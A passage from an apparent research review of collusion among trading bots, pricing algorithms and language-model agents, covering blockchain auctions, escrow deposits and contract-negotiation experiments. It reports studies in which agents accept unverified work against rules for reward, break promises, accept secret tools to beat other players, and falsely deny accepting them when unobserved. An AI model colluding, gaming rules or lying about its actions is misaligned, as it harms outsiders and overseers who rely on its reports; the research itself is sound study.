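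The three economists also ran a laboratory experiment in which 162 students bid in groups of three and could chat before each auction. The students made fewer collusive agreements when the auction ended at a random time than when it ended at a fixed time or when late bids extended it, possibly because a bidder who breaks a deal may win before the others can respond. Arbitrage bots also faced a random ending, but they could respond within about a tenth of a second.

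Gafni also cites research on online auctions of digital collectibles. In some auctions, a bidder placed a high bid to discourage competition and withdrew it at the last moment so that a lower bidder could win cheaply. These bids came to about $940,000. Fake bids that pushed prices up in the seller's interest brought in at least $13 million.

### Learning bidders and newcomers

Polygon, a blockchain closely linked to Ethereum, introduced sealed auctions that last about a quarter of a second. Seoev, Gremyachikh and colleagues (2025) studied 223,356 arbitrage opportunities there between December 2024 and September 2025. They found only 17 searchers, with five to eight active in a typical week. Searchers have to post a deposit before they can bid, which is meant to deter spam but also discourages newcomers who might undercut a cartel.

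Even so, competition seems to have increased. One professional searcher that Seoev and colleagues followed offered a growing share of each trade's value, and by August 2025 the number of active searchers had fallen to five or six. If the searchers had been colluding successfully, their payments should have stayed low.

Seoev and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, to train a program that chose what share of an opportunity's value to bid. The reward favoured profit and penalised lost auctions. They tested the program on past auctions not used in training. When added to the existing bidders, it captured 49 per cent of the profit that a bidder with perfect knowledge of its rivals' bids could have made. When it replaced the market leader, it earned 43 per cent more than the leader had. The second figure is less certain because the team had to estimate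 the losing bids in auctions that the leader had won.

When the program could use information from recent auctions, it won fewer of them (35 per cent instead of 40) but captured more of the possible profit (49 per cent instead of 45), because it avoided overpaying. A cartel member would also bid less and win less often, but the program was only adapting to recorded bids, so its rivals could not respond by lowering their bids or retaliating. Seoev and colleagues leave the question of how real rivals would adapt, and whether they might collude, to later research.

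New competitors can also break up a cartel. In *To Wait or To Probe*, Wu and Öz (2026) modelled arbitrage on the blockchain Base, assuming that new bots enter until the expected profit is zero. If two bots agreed to bid low, a third could outbid them, and they would have to include it or abandon the agreement. Wu and Öz's data from June 2025 to February 2026 show that bots do enter quickly. When a wave of token launches created more opportunities in September 2025, new bots arrived and many soon left.

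Wu and Öz compared bots that find an opportunity before sending a transaction with bots that send many transactions in the hope that one will find something. The second kind made 23 per cent of the arbitrage trades but 95 per cent of the failed attempts, and used a fifth of the computing capacity that Base sells to its users. The study did not test for collusion. If these bots agreed to send fewer attempts, other users would benefit from the freed capacity, although Base would collect less in fees. An agreement among bots to hold back is therefore not always collusion against the public.

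### Bribing whoever orders the transactions

The builder or miner sells places in a block, and it also controls whether commitments take effect. Sun and colleagues, two of whom worked at Flashbots, argue that research on cooperation between AI agents often assumes that a trustworthy mediator enforces the agents' commitments. On a blockchain, the builder or miner has that role, and it can profit from seeing the agents' transactions early.

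Sun and colleagues illustrate the danger with two drivers at a crossing. A signal directs each driver to go fast, proceed with caution or stop. A third of the time, the first driver goes fast and earns 7 points, while the second stops and earns 2. Another third of the time, these roles are reversed. In the remaining third, one driver proceeds with caution and earns 6, while the other stops and earns 2. Each driver averages 4.3 points.

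If one driver bribes the operator to favour it every time, it earns 7, so it gains as long as it pays less than 2.7. The other driver's average falls to 2. A single signal isn't proof of bribery, because an honest operator would send the same one a third of the time. Even five in a row would come from an honest operator once in 243 attempts.

A deposit solves only part of this problem. A driver told to proceed with caution while the other stops could gain 1 point by going fast instead, and the prospect of losing a deposit of more than 1 point would prevent that. But the deposit binds only the drivers, so the operator can still sell the signal.

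The two price-fixing sellers face a similar risk, since a cheat can bribe block producers to leave out the proof of undercutting. How serious the risk is depends largely on how long the other seller has to submit the proof. Suppose seller B has undercut seller A and stands to lose a deposit of 6 to A. If A has only one block to submit the proof, each seller can offer the producer up to 6. If A has ten blocks, B must outbid A in every one, while A pays only once. A then needs to offer only slightly more than 0.6 per block, because B would have to spend more than 6 in total to save its deposit.

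This protection fails if one party controls all ten blocks. But a builder with half the market, as Titan had in May 2026, would build ten blocks in a row only about once in a thousand attempts if each block were independent of the others. A deposit scheme that allows a day for reports is therefore hard to defeat by bribery. Contracts that must act within one block, such as those in the fee auction, are much more vulnerable to it.

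A block producer can also take A's reward for reporting B. If the contract pays B's deposit to whoever first proves a breach, the producer can copy A's proof into its own transaction and place that transaction first. B still loses its deposit, but A gets nothing and has less reason to monitor B. The sellers can prevent this by naming A in the contract as the only possible recipient.

Miners can sometimes gain by rewriting recent blocks to take the profits for themselves. Daian and colleagues call this a "time-bandit" attack, and they found one block in which an arbitrage brought in 101.6 ether, when the standard block reward was 3. An escrow contract that paid out a similar sum could create the same incentive if reordering transactions would send the money to the attacker.

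Ethereum's validators now lose part of their deposits if they sign conflicting blocks, but the penalty has to be larger than the gain to deter them. The gain was larger in April 2023, in the 20-million-dollar case mentioned in the first section, when a validator took the money from sandwich bots by replacing a block after seeing its contents. This led to a criminal case.

Producers would have less power if they could not read transactions before deciding their order. Sarenche and Liu mention encryption as a way to hide searchers' bids until the deadline. Encryption could also protect A's proof of undercutting from being copied or singled out for exclusion, which would make the price-fixing contract more reliable.

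## Trading and pricing algorithms that collude without contracts

On Ethereum, the bots' small raises could reflect cooperation or the minimum raise that the software required, and researchers could not tell which from the public data. Simulations make such questions easier to answer, because researchers can copy a running market, make one agent cheat and watch how the others respond. In several simulations, learning algorithms earned more than they would have under competition, without a contract, a deposit or any communication. Some would have punished an agent that cheated, but others would not have responded and earned the extra money only because they all made the same mistake.

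### Pricing algorithms

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that much later work builds on. Two simulated sellers repeatedly set prices, and each gradually loses customers as its price rises above the other's. Both use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimated earnings for each price in each situation. According to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish deviations, without communicating. Tran and Yu confirmed this with Q-learners in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). When they made one seller cut its price, the other responded in the next period with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first seller lost money overall.

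Q-learners often need millions of periods of practice. At one price change a minute, three million periods would take almost six years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that newer methods can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about five weeks at the same pace. But the learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable in only 36 per cent of his simulations.

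Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learners with language models, which need no practice in the market because their training already gives them some knowledge of business. These agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Harmless-looking changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The study also found that the models' concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

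### A market with informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the experiment from shops to financial markets. In each period of their simulation, a few informed traders, who represent firms with good forecasts such as hedge funds, know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. "Information-insensitive" investors ignore the news, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the total of the informed and noise traders' orders and sets the price, trying to keep it close to the asset's true value and to avoid holding a large position itself.

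Informed traders face a dilemma much like that of the two sellers in the first section. Suppose two traders know that an asset that usually sells for 100 dollars will turn out to be worth 112, and each share they buy raises the price by 1 dollar. If each buys 4 shares, the price rises to 108, and each earns 4 dollars a share, or 16 in total. If each buys only 3, the price rises to 106 and each earns 18. The table lists trader A's earnings first.

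| | B buys 3 shares | B buys 4 shares |
|---|---|---|
| A buys 3 shares | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| A buys 4 shares | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

Each trader does better by buying 4 shares whatever the other does, though both would be better off if each bought 3. Dou and colleagues' formulas give 4 shares each under competition and 3 each under a perfect cartel. The cartel also makes the price less informative, because its price of 106 reflects half of the good news, while the competitive price of 108 reflects two thirds.

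Dou and colleagues let Q-learning algorithms choose the informed traders' orders. After each period, an algorithm updates its estimate for the order it has just placed:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets the weight on the latest experience, and ρ sets the weight on future profits. Dou and colleagues used α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.95. If the old estimate is 300, the algorithm earns 20 and its highest estimate for the next situation is 320, the new estimate is 0.99 × 300 + 0.01 × (20 + 0.95 × 320), or 300.24. All other estimates stay the same. A situation consists of the asset's price and value in the previous period and its value now. The algorithm mostly places random orders at first, and later almost always chooses the order with the highest estimate.

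For each setting, Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations and continued each until no trader had changed its strategy for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. That is far too long for learning in a live market, but Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets first.

### Punishment set off by the price

When there was little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, two algorithms captured about three quarters of the difference between competitive and cartel profits. Their profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level, compared with about 12.5 per cent for a perfect cartel.

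The algorithms did this by punishing sharp price movements. Dou and colleagues disturbed the price with unexpected noise orders of different sizes. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of a trader's usual order did not change what the algorithms did next. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all made both algorithms trade aggressively in the next period, and by similar amounts, as if the price had crossed a threshold. The algorithms reacted again, more weakly, one period later. In another test, Dou and colleagues made one algorithm place a larger order than usual. It earned more in that period, but both algorithms then traded aggressively and lost money. When the team withheld the previous price from the algorithms, the extra profits disappeared, which is strong evidence that the reactions to the price had sustained those profits.

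The algorithms can learn to punish without reasoning about punishment. While everyone trades at random, large orders earn more, so the algorithms learn to prefer them. Once they all place large orders, these orders earn less, and the algorithms lower their estimates of what large orders earn. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that small orders do better after a period in which the price moved moderately. Small orders also keep the price moving moderately, which sustains the pattern. After a sharp movement, large orders are still the better choice, so a trader that breaks the pattern sets off a round of aggressive trading.

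This works only if the price is a good signal of what the other traders did. Dou and colleagues proved that such punishment cannot sustain collusion when there is too much noise trading, because the price then moves sharply whether or not anyone has cheated. A deposit scheme has the same problem when false alarms are as common as correct ones. They also proved that the punishment fails when there are too few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then concentrates on inferring the asset's value from orders, so the informed traders must trade cautiously to hide their information, and most of the price movement comes from noise.

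### A shared learning error

In markets where punishment was impossible, the algorithms still earned more than under competition. When Dou and colleagues made one algorithm place a larger order, it gained at the other's expense, and the other did not react. The first algorithm then returned to its usual order, even though a larger order would have earned it more.

Dou and colleagues trace this to what they call over-pruning, a bias in how the algorithms learn from noisy results. Suppose a large order is worth 10 on average and a small one 8. A run of good luck might raise the estimate for the large order to 13, but the algorithm then keeps placing large orders, and further experience brings the estimate back to 10. If bad luck lowers the estimate to 7, the algorithm switches to small orders and seldom places a large one again, so it rarely gets the experience that would correct the mistake.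 Noise affects large orders most, so the algorithms tend to abandon them. All the traders end up placing small orders, as they would in a cartel.

Tran and Yu found the same pattern with their own Q-learning traders. A trader that broke the pattern for one period gained 23 per cent of a period's competitive profit, and its rival did not react. Algorithms that counted only current-period profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded with even more restraint. The restraint disappeared when Tran and Yu had the algorithms also update their estimates for orders they had not placed.

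More noise weakens punishment but strengthens over-pruning. Profits were therefore highest in very quiet and very noisy markets and lower in between. Algorithms that valued future profits more colluded more in quiet markets, but patience made little difference in noisy ones because it matters only for punishment. In both kinds of market, adding traders eventually reduced the extra profits.

Calling all of this collusion is controversial. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest for over-pruning, because these traders don't react to one another, which even tacit collusion requires. Dou and colleagues count over-pruning as collusion because the traders earn more than they would under competition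 and each could gain by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues might not classify it that way.

The two mechanisms have largely the same effect on everyone else. Under both, prices reflected less of what the informed traders knew and the market became less liquid. In one quiet market, the two algorithms each earned about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost the combined 108. In a noisy market, the algorithms earned the same amount, but 88 came from those investors and 20 from the noise traders. The two mechanisms may need different remedies, however. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the algorithms' memory might prevent punishment but make over-pruning worse.

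In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues suggested that collusion is easier when firms build their trading systems on similar AI models. They also argued that no trader would switch to a better algorithm, because the others would follow until nobody made much profit. That argument is weak because the first trader to switch would earn more until the others caught up, which is the same temptation a seller has to undercut a cartel.

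### Would anyone punish a cheat?

High prices alone do not show whether a cartel has any means of enforcement. To test for it, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including all future random draws, and make one seller cut its price for one period in the copy. Any difference in the other seller's prices must then come from the cut. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one cuts to 1.63, a seller that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original. A seller that only maximises its current profit will also lower its price, by 29 to 44 per cent of the cut. Tran and Yu conclude that a seller is enforcing high prices only if it lowers its price by more than that and the cut loses money for the seller that made it.

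Tran and Yu used this test on small language models they had trained by reinforcement learning, mostly one with 0.6 billion parameters. In their pricing game, a product costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is 1.47 and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Before training, the model charged far too much and sold little. They trained it against different partners and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

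Models trained against copies of themselves learned to add 0.50 to their cost, which put them close to the competitive price, and did not respond to each other's price cuts. Other models trained against a partner that always copied their last price. They learned that high prices were profitable, because the partner would match any cut. But they never learned to match cuts themselves, so when two of them were paired, either could have lowered its price without the other matching the cut.

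In a third set of runs, the training partner cheated, undercutting the monopoly price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of the periods. It stopped for ten periods only if the model responded with a costly price war. The models learned to match the cuts, which was immediately profitable because the partner soon raised its price again, but none learned to start a price war.

| Training partner | Runs | Pairs with high prices | Pairs that enforced them |
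|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model's last price | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cheats | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Cheats, with price wars forced into training | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Typical pairs from the first two rows charged 2 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. A regulator could not have told from prices alone which pairs would punish cheating.

With only nine runs, the true rate of enforcement could plausibly be between 14 and 79 per cent. Enforcement was also weak where it occurred. Price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable, while cuts of 20 per cent lost money. In one pair, a seller that cut its price by 10 per cent gained 0.395 of a period's competitive profit, then lost 0.434 in the next period when the other seller copied the cut. Such a cut is unprofitable only if the chance of another round is above about 91 per cent.

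The models failed to learn price wars because they hardly ever tried them. In each of the nine runs, the model started one 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war, all four models learned to start them, but three started them mostly in situations like those where training had forced them to. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

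Tran and Yu also tested language models that had instructions but no training in the market. Of the nine pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating. It fully matched a rival's 10 per cent price cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Other models also mentioned them but never retaliated, so an agent's written responses are a poor guide to its behaviour.

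These results cast doubt on some of the evidence that language models punish each other. Fish and colleagues inferred punishment partly from prices that followed a rival's earlier prices. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model that considered only its current profit and so had no reason to punish. This does not contradict the high prices that Fish and colleagues observed. Tran and Yu also did not test GPT-4, which the earlier study had used, and the models they trained were tiny by 2026 standards. They note that longer memories, negotiation or explicit coordination devices might enable collusion that their tests did not reveal.

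### When the reward stops or the partner changes

Collusion that depends on habit can outlast the reason it began. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that check computer code and then accept or reject each other's findings. The rules let an agent accept only after reading its partner's full work log. But the logs are at least 2,000 characters long and each message holds at most 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. Agents earn 10 points, though, for correctly judging whether their partner did the task properly, which usually means accepting. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

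Cahyono saved 45 histories, 15 for each of three models, at the point where a pair of agents had colluded twice. He then resumed each history under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
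| Penalty and audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to continue it. Taking away 10 points for each forbidden acceptance had no significant effect unless a message explained why, and even then the penalty worked well only on GPT-6-Luna.

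With the reward stopped, newcomers never accepted unverified work, but their experienced partners still did so in 73, 99 or 56 per cent of their verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward in place, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one experienced agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new ones. For Gemini the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15, while DeepSeek pairs always colluded again within that time. Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model.

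These agents had less temptation to betray each other than members of a price cartel do, because accepting usually earned the most points. How much harm they did is also debatable. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work, the experienced agents wrongly accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. He also tried the experiment with price-setting agents, but new agents had no competitive habit to return to, so he could not tell persistence from inertia. His results therefore show how a shared habit survives, but not whether a price-fixing agreement would survive in the same way.

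### What escrow could add, and what it would cost

None of these experiments gave the agents a smart contract, so the effect of a deposit has to be inferred. A deposit would probably help collusion most when agents meet for the first time. Cahyono cites earlier work in which Q-learning sellers stopped colluding when they faced a new rival, because each had adapted to the one it trained with. A contract could make the high price the better choice from the first round. But the agents would have to understand it, and the weak effect of Cahyono's unexplained penalty suggests that some language models might ignore a deposit unless someone pointed it out. A deposit also would not remove the rule that led his newcomers to refuse.

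Escrow could also sustain collusion in larger groups. In the example with two informed traders, the most profitable way to cheat is to buy 4.5 shares instead of 3. This gains 2.25, so a deposit of slightly more than 2.25 from each trader is enough to deter it. Nine traders would share the same cartel profit of 36, or 4 each, and each could gain about 7.1 by cheating. If only the threat of a permanent return to competition deterred cheating, the chance of another round would have to be above 74 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for two traders. Deposits would work however many rounds were expected, but the group would have to lock up about 64 in total instead of 4.5.

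The same is true of sellers that expect to meet only a few times. For Tran and Yu's undefended pairs, the best one-period price cut gained about 0.47 of a period's competitive profit. A deposit slightly larger than that would deter the cut even in the last round, when no later punishment is possible. If the agents traded on the blockchain, a contract could also read each account's orders directly, so noise would no longer hide a breach. But a trader could still cheat through a second account that the contract did not cover.

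Two sellers could easily afford this, since each would lock up about half a period's competitive profit to gain about that much extra in every period. The public record may be a greater drawback. A public contract shows which accounts joined, when, and what they would lose by lowering their prices, whereas algorithms that only react to each other leave no agreement to find, and competition law may not reach them. Agents that already collude tacitly would therefore gain little from a contract and might create evidence that investigators would otherwise lack.

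## Language-model agents that write binding contracts

The pricing and trading algorithms could not make binding promises. In other experiments, agents could propose contracts that the simulator enforced. Both reinforcement learners and language models used these contracts to earn more, mostly in games with no outsiders to harm. In a separate experiment, most language models accepted a secret way to cooperate against other players, but nothing bound them to their promises.

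### Contracts for reinforcement learners

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error. Before a game starts, one agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for transferring reward between the agents based on their actions. If any agent vetoes it, they play the original game. If all accept, they can still choose any action, but the simulator makes the agreed payments automatically.

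In the first example, a prisoner's dilemma, the contract makes a defector pay the other agent a fine. The fine works like the two sellers' deposits in the first section, except that the simulator takes it directly from the defector's reward, so nobody has to lock up money.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that self-interested agents with a wide enough choice of contracts reach the highest total reward available to them in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat that it would not carry out. The proof assumes that the agents can see the full state of the game and that only one of them offers a contract. The contract must also identify who broke the plan, and the fines may have to be as large as the most an agent could earn in the whole game.

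The total counts only the agents that sign, not the sellers' customers. The two sellers reach the highest total, 20, when both charge the high price. The theorem therefore predicts that sellers with access to such contracts will form a cartel.

It also predicts that the agent making the offer will keep the entire gain, because the others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than they would be without one. A seller could demand a signing fee of 5 and end up with 15, while its rival gets 5, the same as under competition. If several agents can make offers, the result no longer holds, because an agent may use its own offer to improve what it would get by rejecting another agent's.

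Christoffersen and colleagues tested two, four and eight agents in five games. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns no reward, so selfish agents leave it to others. The contract lets agents pay whoever removes waste. The researchers fixed the form of each contract, and the agents chose a single number, such as the payment for each piece of waste removed.

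In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total at all three group sizes. Standard training worked less well in harder games, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to play under them. The team therefore had the agents play under random contracts first, then learn which ones to propose and accept. In the three most complex games, these agents did at least as well as a single program trained to control all of them, except in a two-player game with so many apples that the players hardly competed.

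### Early tests with language models

A language model can read a contract's terms without being trained on the game. Flashbots, which had opened the private bidding channel for arbitrage bots, sponsored an early test of this. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fixed the form of the contracts and let GPT-4 agents choose the size of the payments.

In one prompt used by Yan and colleagues, two shops sell coconuts and each sets a high or low price. They earn 20 dollars each if both prices are low and 10 each if both are high. If only one shop sets a high price, it earns 30 and the other earns nothing. GPT-4 proposed an agreement in which a shop that charges the high price pays the other 15 dollars, and explained that a shop breaking the agreement would then earn 15 instead of 20. Any penalty above 10 would have worked. Customers would benefit from this agreement, but swapping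 the words "high" and "low" would turn it into a price cartel with the same incentives. Yan and colleagues do not report trying that version.

Contracts raised the group's total by 40 per cent in a public-goods game and by 33 per cent in an apple-picking game. The reported gain in the prisoner's dilemma, from 20 to 60, is harder to interpret because the two coconut shops in that game could earn at most 40 between them. Giving the agents more control over the contract terms made their results worse. According to Flashbots' *FRP-38*, a short summary of the project, GPT-4 agents sometimes agreed not to pick certain apples, picked them anyway and paid the penalty.

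In one version of the apple game, only half of the players could sign contracts, and they earned 28.6 per cent more than the others. The reported average was 2.96 apples per player, so the others must have earned about 2.6 each, almost exactly what players earned when nobody had contracts. The players with contracts earned more without making the others clearly worse off, although this result comes from only five runs.

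*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation, using six newer models and four games. Without any of these supports, the models always defected. Contracts and mediators worked best. A mediator is a program with published rules that can choose an agent's move for it. Repeated play was much less effective when partners kept changing, which supports the earlier inference that deposits would help most between agents that have not met before. The models usually explained their choices at least partly by self-interest, so they did not need to be generous to use a contract well.

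### A board game with promises

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let language models negotiate more of the terms themselves. Their test, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a four-by-four board. The players, Red and Blue, both start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Each move uses up a chip of the same colour as the square. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the corner squares.

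A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so the highest possible combined score is 140 points, or 70 each if both players have the same number of chips left. On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can reach the goal without the other's chips. On another 20 neither can, and on the remaining 40 only Red can.

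In the main version of the game, the players promise to spend their own chips on some of each other's later moves, and cannot simply swap chips. When the time comes to spend a promised chip, a player can refuse and keep it, which is worth 5 points, even if this leaves its partner stranded with nothing. A player is most tempted to refuse when it no longer needs help, for example because both squares next to the goal are its own colour.

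The researchers told the models to be selfish and to cooperate only when they would strictly benefit. Each of the six models played against a copy of itself. Without contracts, the models broke 32 per cent of their promises on average, but the rate ranged from 1 per cent for Haiku-4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

### Three types of contract

Before the first move, the players could negotiate one of three types of contract, depending on the test. They had up to eight turns to agree:

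- A chip contract lists the squares where one player will pay for the other. A separate judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns the agreement into code, and both players must approve it. The game then makes each payment automatically. A player that has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
- A natural-language contract covers the same kind of deal but has no code. The judge reads the whole negotiation before each move and decides whether the partner has to pay.
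- A points contract states how many points, up to 20, each player will give the other if it reaches the goal. The judge turns this into code too, and the game transfers the points at the end.

Two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated the following chip contract on a board where neither could finish alone. Rows and columns are numbered from zero.

| Square (row, column) | Player making the move | Player paying | Chip |
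|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Red | Blue | Blue |
| 2, 1 | Red | Blue | Blue |
| 3, 2 | Red | Blue | Blue |
| 2, 0 | Blue | Red | Red |
| 3, 1 | Blue | Red | Red |
| 3, 3 | Blue | Red | Green |

Blue rejected Red's first offer because it named the wrong squares, and the second because it left one red square unpaid. Blue falsely claimed that it could finish alone, and also asked for a green chip. Red agreed. Each player now pays for three of the other's moves, so if both follow the routes they described, they each finish with 70 points.

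### What the contracts changed

The table gives each model's score as a percentage of the best possible total, averaged over all boards.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract (%) | No contract | Chip contract | Natural-language contract | Points contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 72 | 88 | 76 | 73 |
| Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 91 | 93 | 79 | 89 |
| LLaMA Maverick | 13 | 97 | 96 | 77 | 99 |
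| LLaMA Scout | 53 | 84 | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39 | 66 | 90 | 81 | 69 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94 | 52 | 82 | 60 | 53 |
| Average | 32 | 77 | 89 | 75 | 78 |

Chip contracts helped most, and nearly all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had the lowest scores without a contract. The share of games in which both players finished rose from 60 to 79 per cent. When players could swap chips immediately, contracts raised the average score only from 81 to 84 per cent. This suggests that the contracts helped mainly by guaranteeing later payments.

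Natural-language contracts did not help on average. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 46 per cent of games with a natural-language contract, compared with 61 per cent with no contract. The judge made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved payments, too few to explain the difference. Natural-language and chip contracts covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to reach the goal. But players with a natural-language contract made fewer of the extra deals they still needed, often on the grounds that they already had a contract.

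Points contracts produced the most one-sided terms. On one board where only Blue needed help, GPT-4.1 playing Red obtained 18 of Blue's points and promised none in return. On such boards, GPT-4.1 as Red gained a net 12.9 points on average when the players could see each other's position and chips, but only 5.1 when they could not. Under chip contracts, the weaker player's score rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger player's did not rise significantly. The models were therefore much worse at exploiting a strong position than the agents in Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, although the models negotiated back and forth instead of responding to a single offer.

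Binding terms mattered most when one partner was unreliable. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on the boards where each needed the other. When Qwen moved first, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises, and GPT-4.1 averaged 3 points to Qwen's 52. With a chip contract, both averages rose, to 49 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for Qwen. With a points contract, GPT-4.1 averaged only 4.

A points contract only changes what an agent earns, so the agent still has to work out that helping its partner is in its own interest. A chip contract makes the payment on the agent's behalf. A cartel's deposits against undercutting are closer to the points contract, while the auction contracts that bid for their owners are closer to the chip contract. An unreliable agent might therefore break a price-fixing deal despite a deposit, but it could not do so if the contract set its prices.

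This evidence is limited. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each board, although five runs with GPT-4.1 gave similar results. The prompts told each player its best route, and all six models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. The game also had only two players, so they had nobody to collude against, and Wyse and colleagues leave collusion to later work.

### An offer to collude

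*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) studies games that do have outsiders. In Liar's Bar, four players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. The paper also uses a text version of Cleanup in which players can freeze one another for a few turns.

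One player received an offer of a secret tool to share with a partner of its choice. The tool was either a private message channel or a source of strategic hints. In the standard offer, the player read that the tool would help the pair beat the others and was "unfair to other players". The player could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, as a private way to share information or receive guidance, both often accepted. The table shows how often these two models, as well as GPT-4.1 and four newer models, accepted each offer.

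| Model | Channel, called unfair (%) | Channel, neutral (%) | Hints, called unfair (%) | Hints, neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

When the offer spelled out the ethical problems, acceptance fell to between 0 and 16 per cent among the larger of the original twelve models, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time. Removing the instruction to maximise points and survival also affected some models. GPT-4.1 then accepted the hints only 14 per cent of the time, though it still always accepted the channel.

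Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether models accepted the unfair tools because they came from the game's designer, since a player in a game of bluffing might reasonably treat such tools as part of the rules. When the tools were no longer attributed to the designer, most models accepted them as often as before. But the ten models that accepted the unfair tools also accepted openly fair ones at least 95 per cent of the time, so their answers may reflect a tendency to accept anything useful more than a tendency to collude.

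Requiring the partner's consent was an important safeguard. GPT-4.1 accepted every standard offer of the channel, but only 30 per cent of those offers led to an alliance, largely because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude refused.

### What the allies did

Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models play with the tools. In Liar's Bar, players with the channel challenged 31 per cent of claims instead of 98 per cent, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. The outsiders averaged 3.1 points, compared with 3.9 in games without the channel. In Cleanup, the outsiders' average fell from 5.5 points to 0.3, while the allies' own scores did not rise significantly.

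About three quarters of the messages in Liar's Bar included a promise not to challenge the partner. Nothing enforced these promises, and a player could have earned 2 points by exposing its partner's bluff. However, the researchers' wording may have encouraged the promises, because the published template for inviting a partner lists never challenging the other player as one of the terms.

In a further test, the researchers asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool. The models falsely denied it in 72 of 456 cases, and nearly all of these false denials occurred when the observer could not check the record. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting fair tools, so a denial did not always mean that a model was hiding something unfair. An observer could check the record on a public blockchain, but only after working out which account belonged to which agent.

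### The missing experiment

Language-model agents do not appear to have used escrow to enforce a cartel in any published experiment. Tran and Yu's pricing agents had no contracts, and *Breaking the Secret* uses deposits to discourage collusion.

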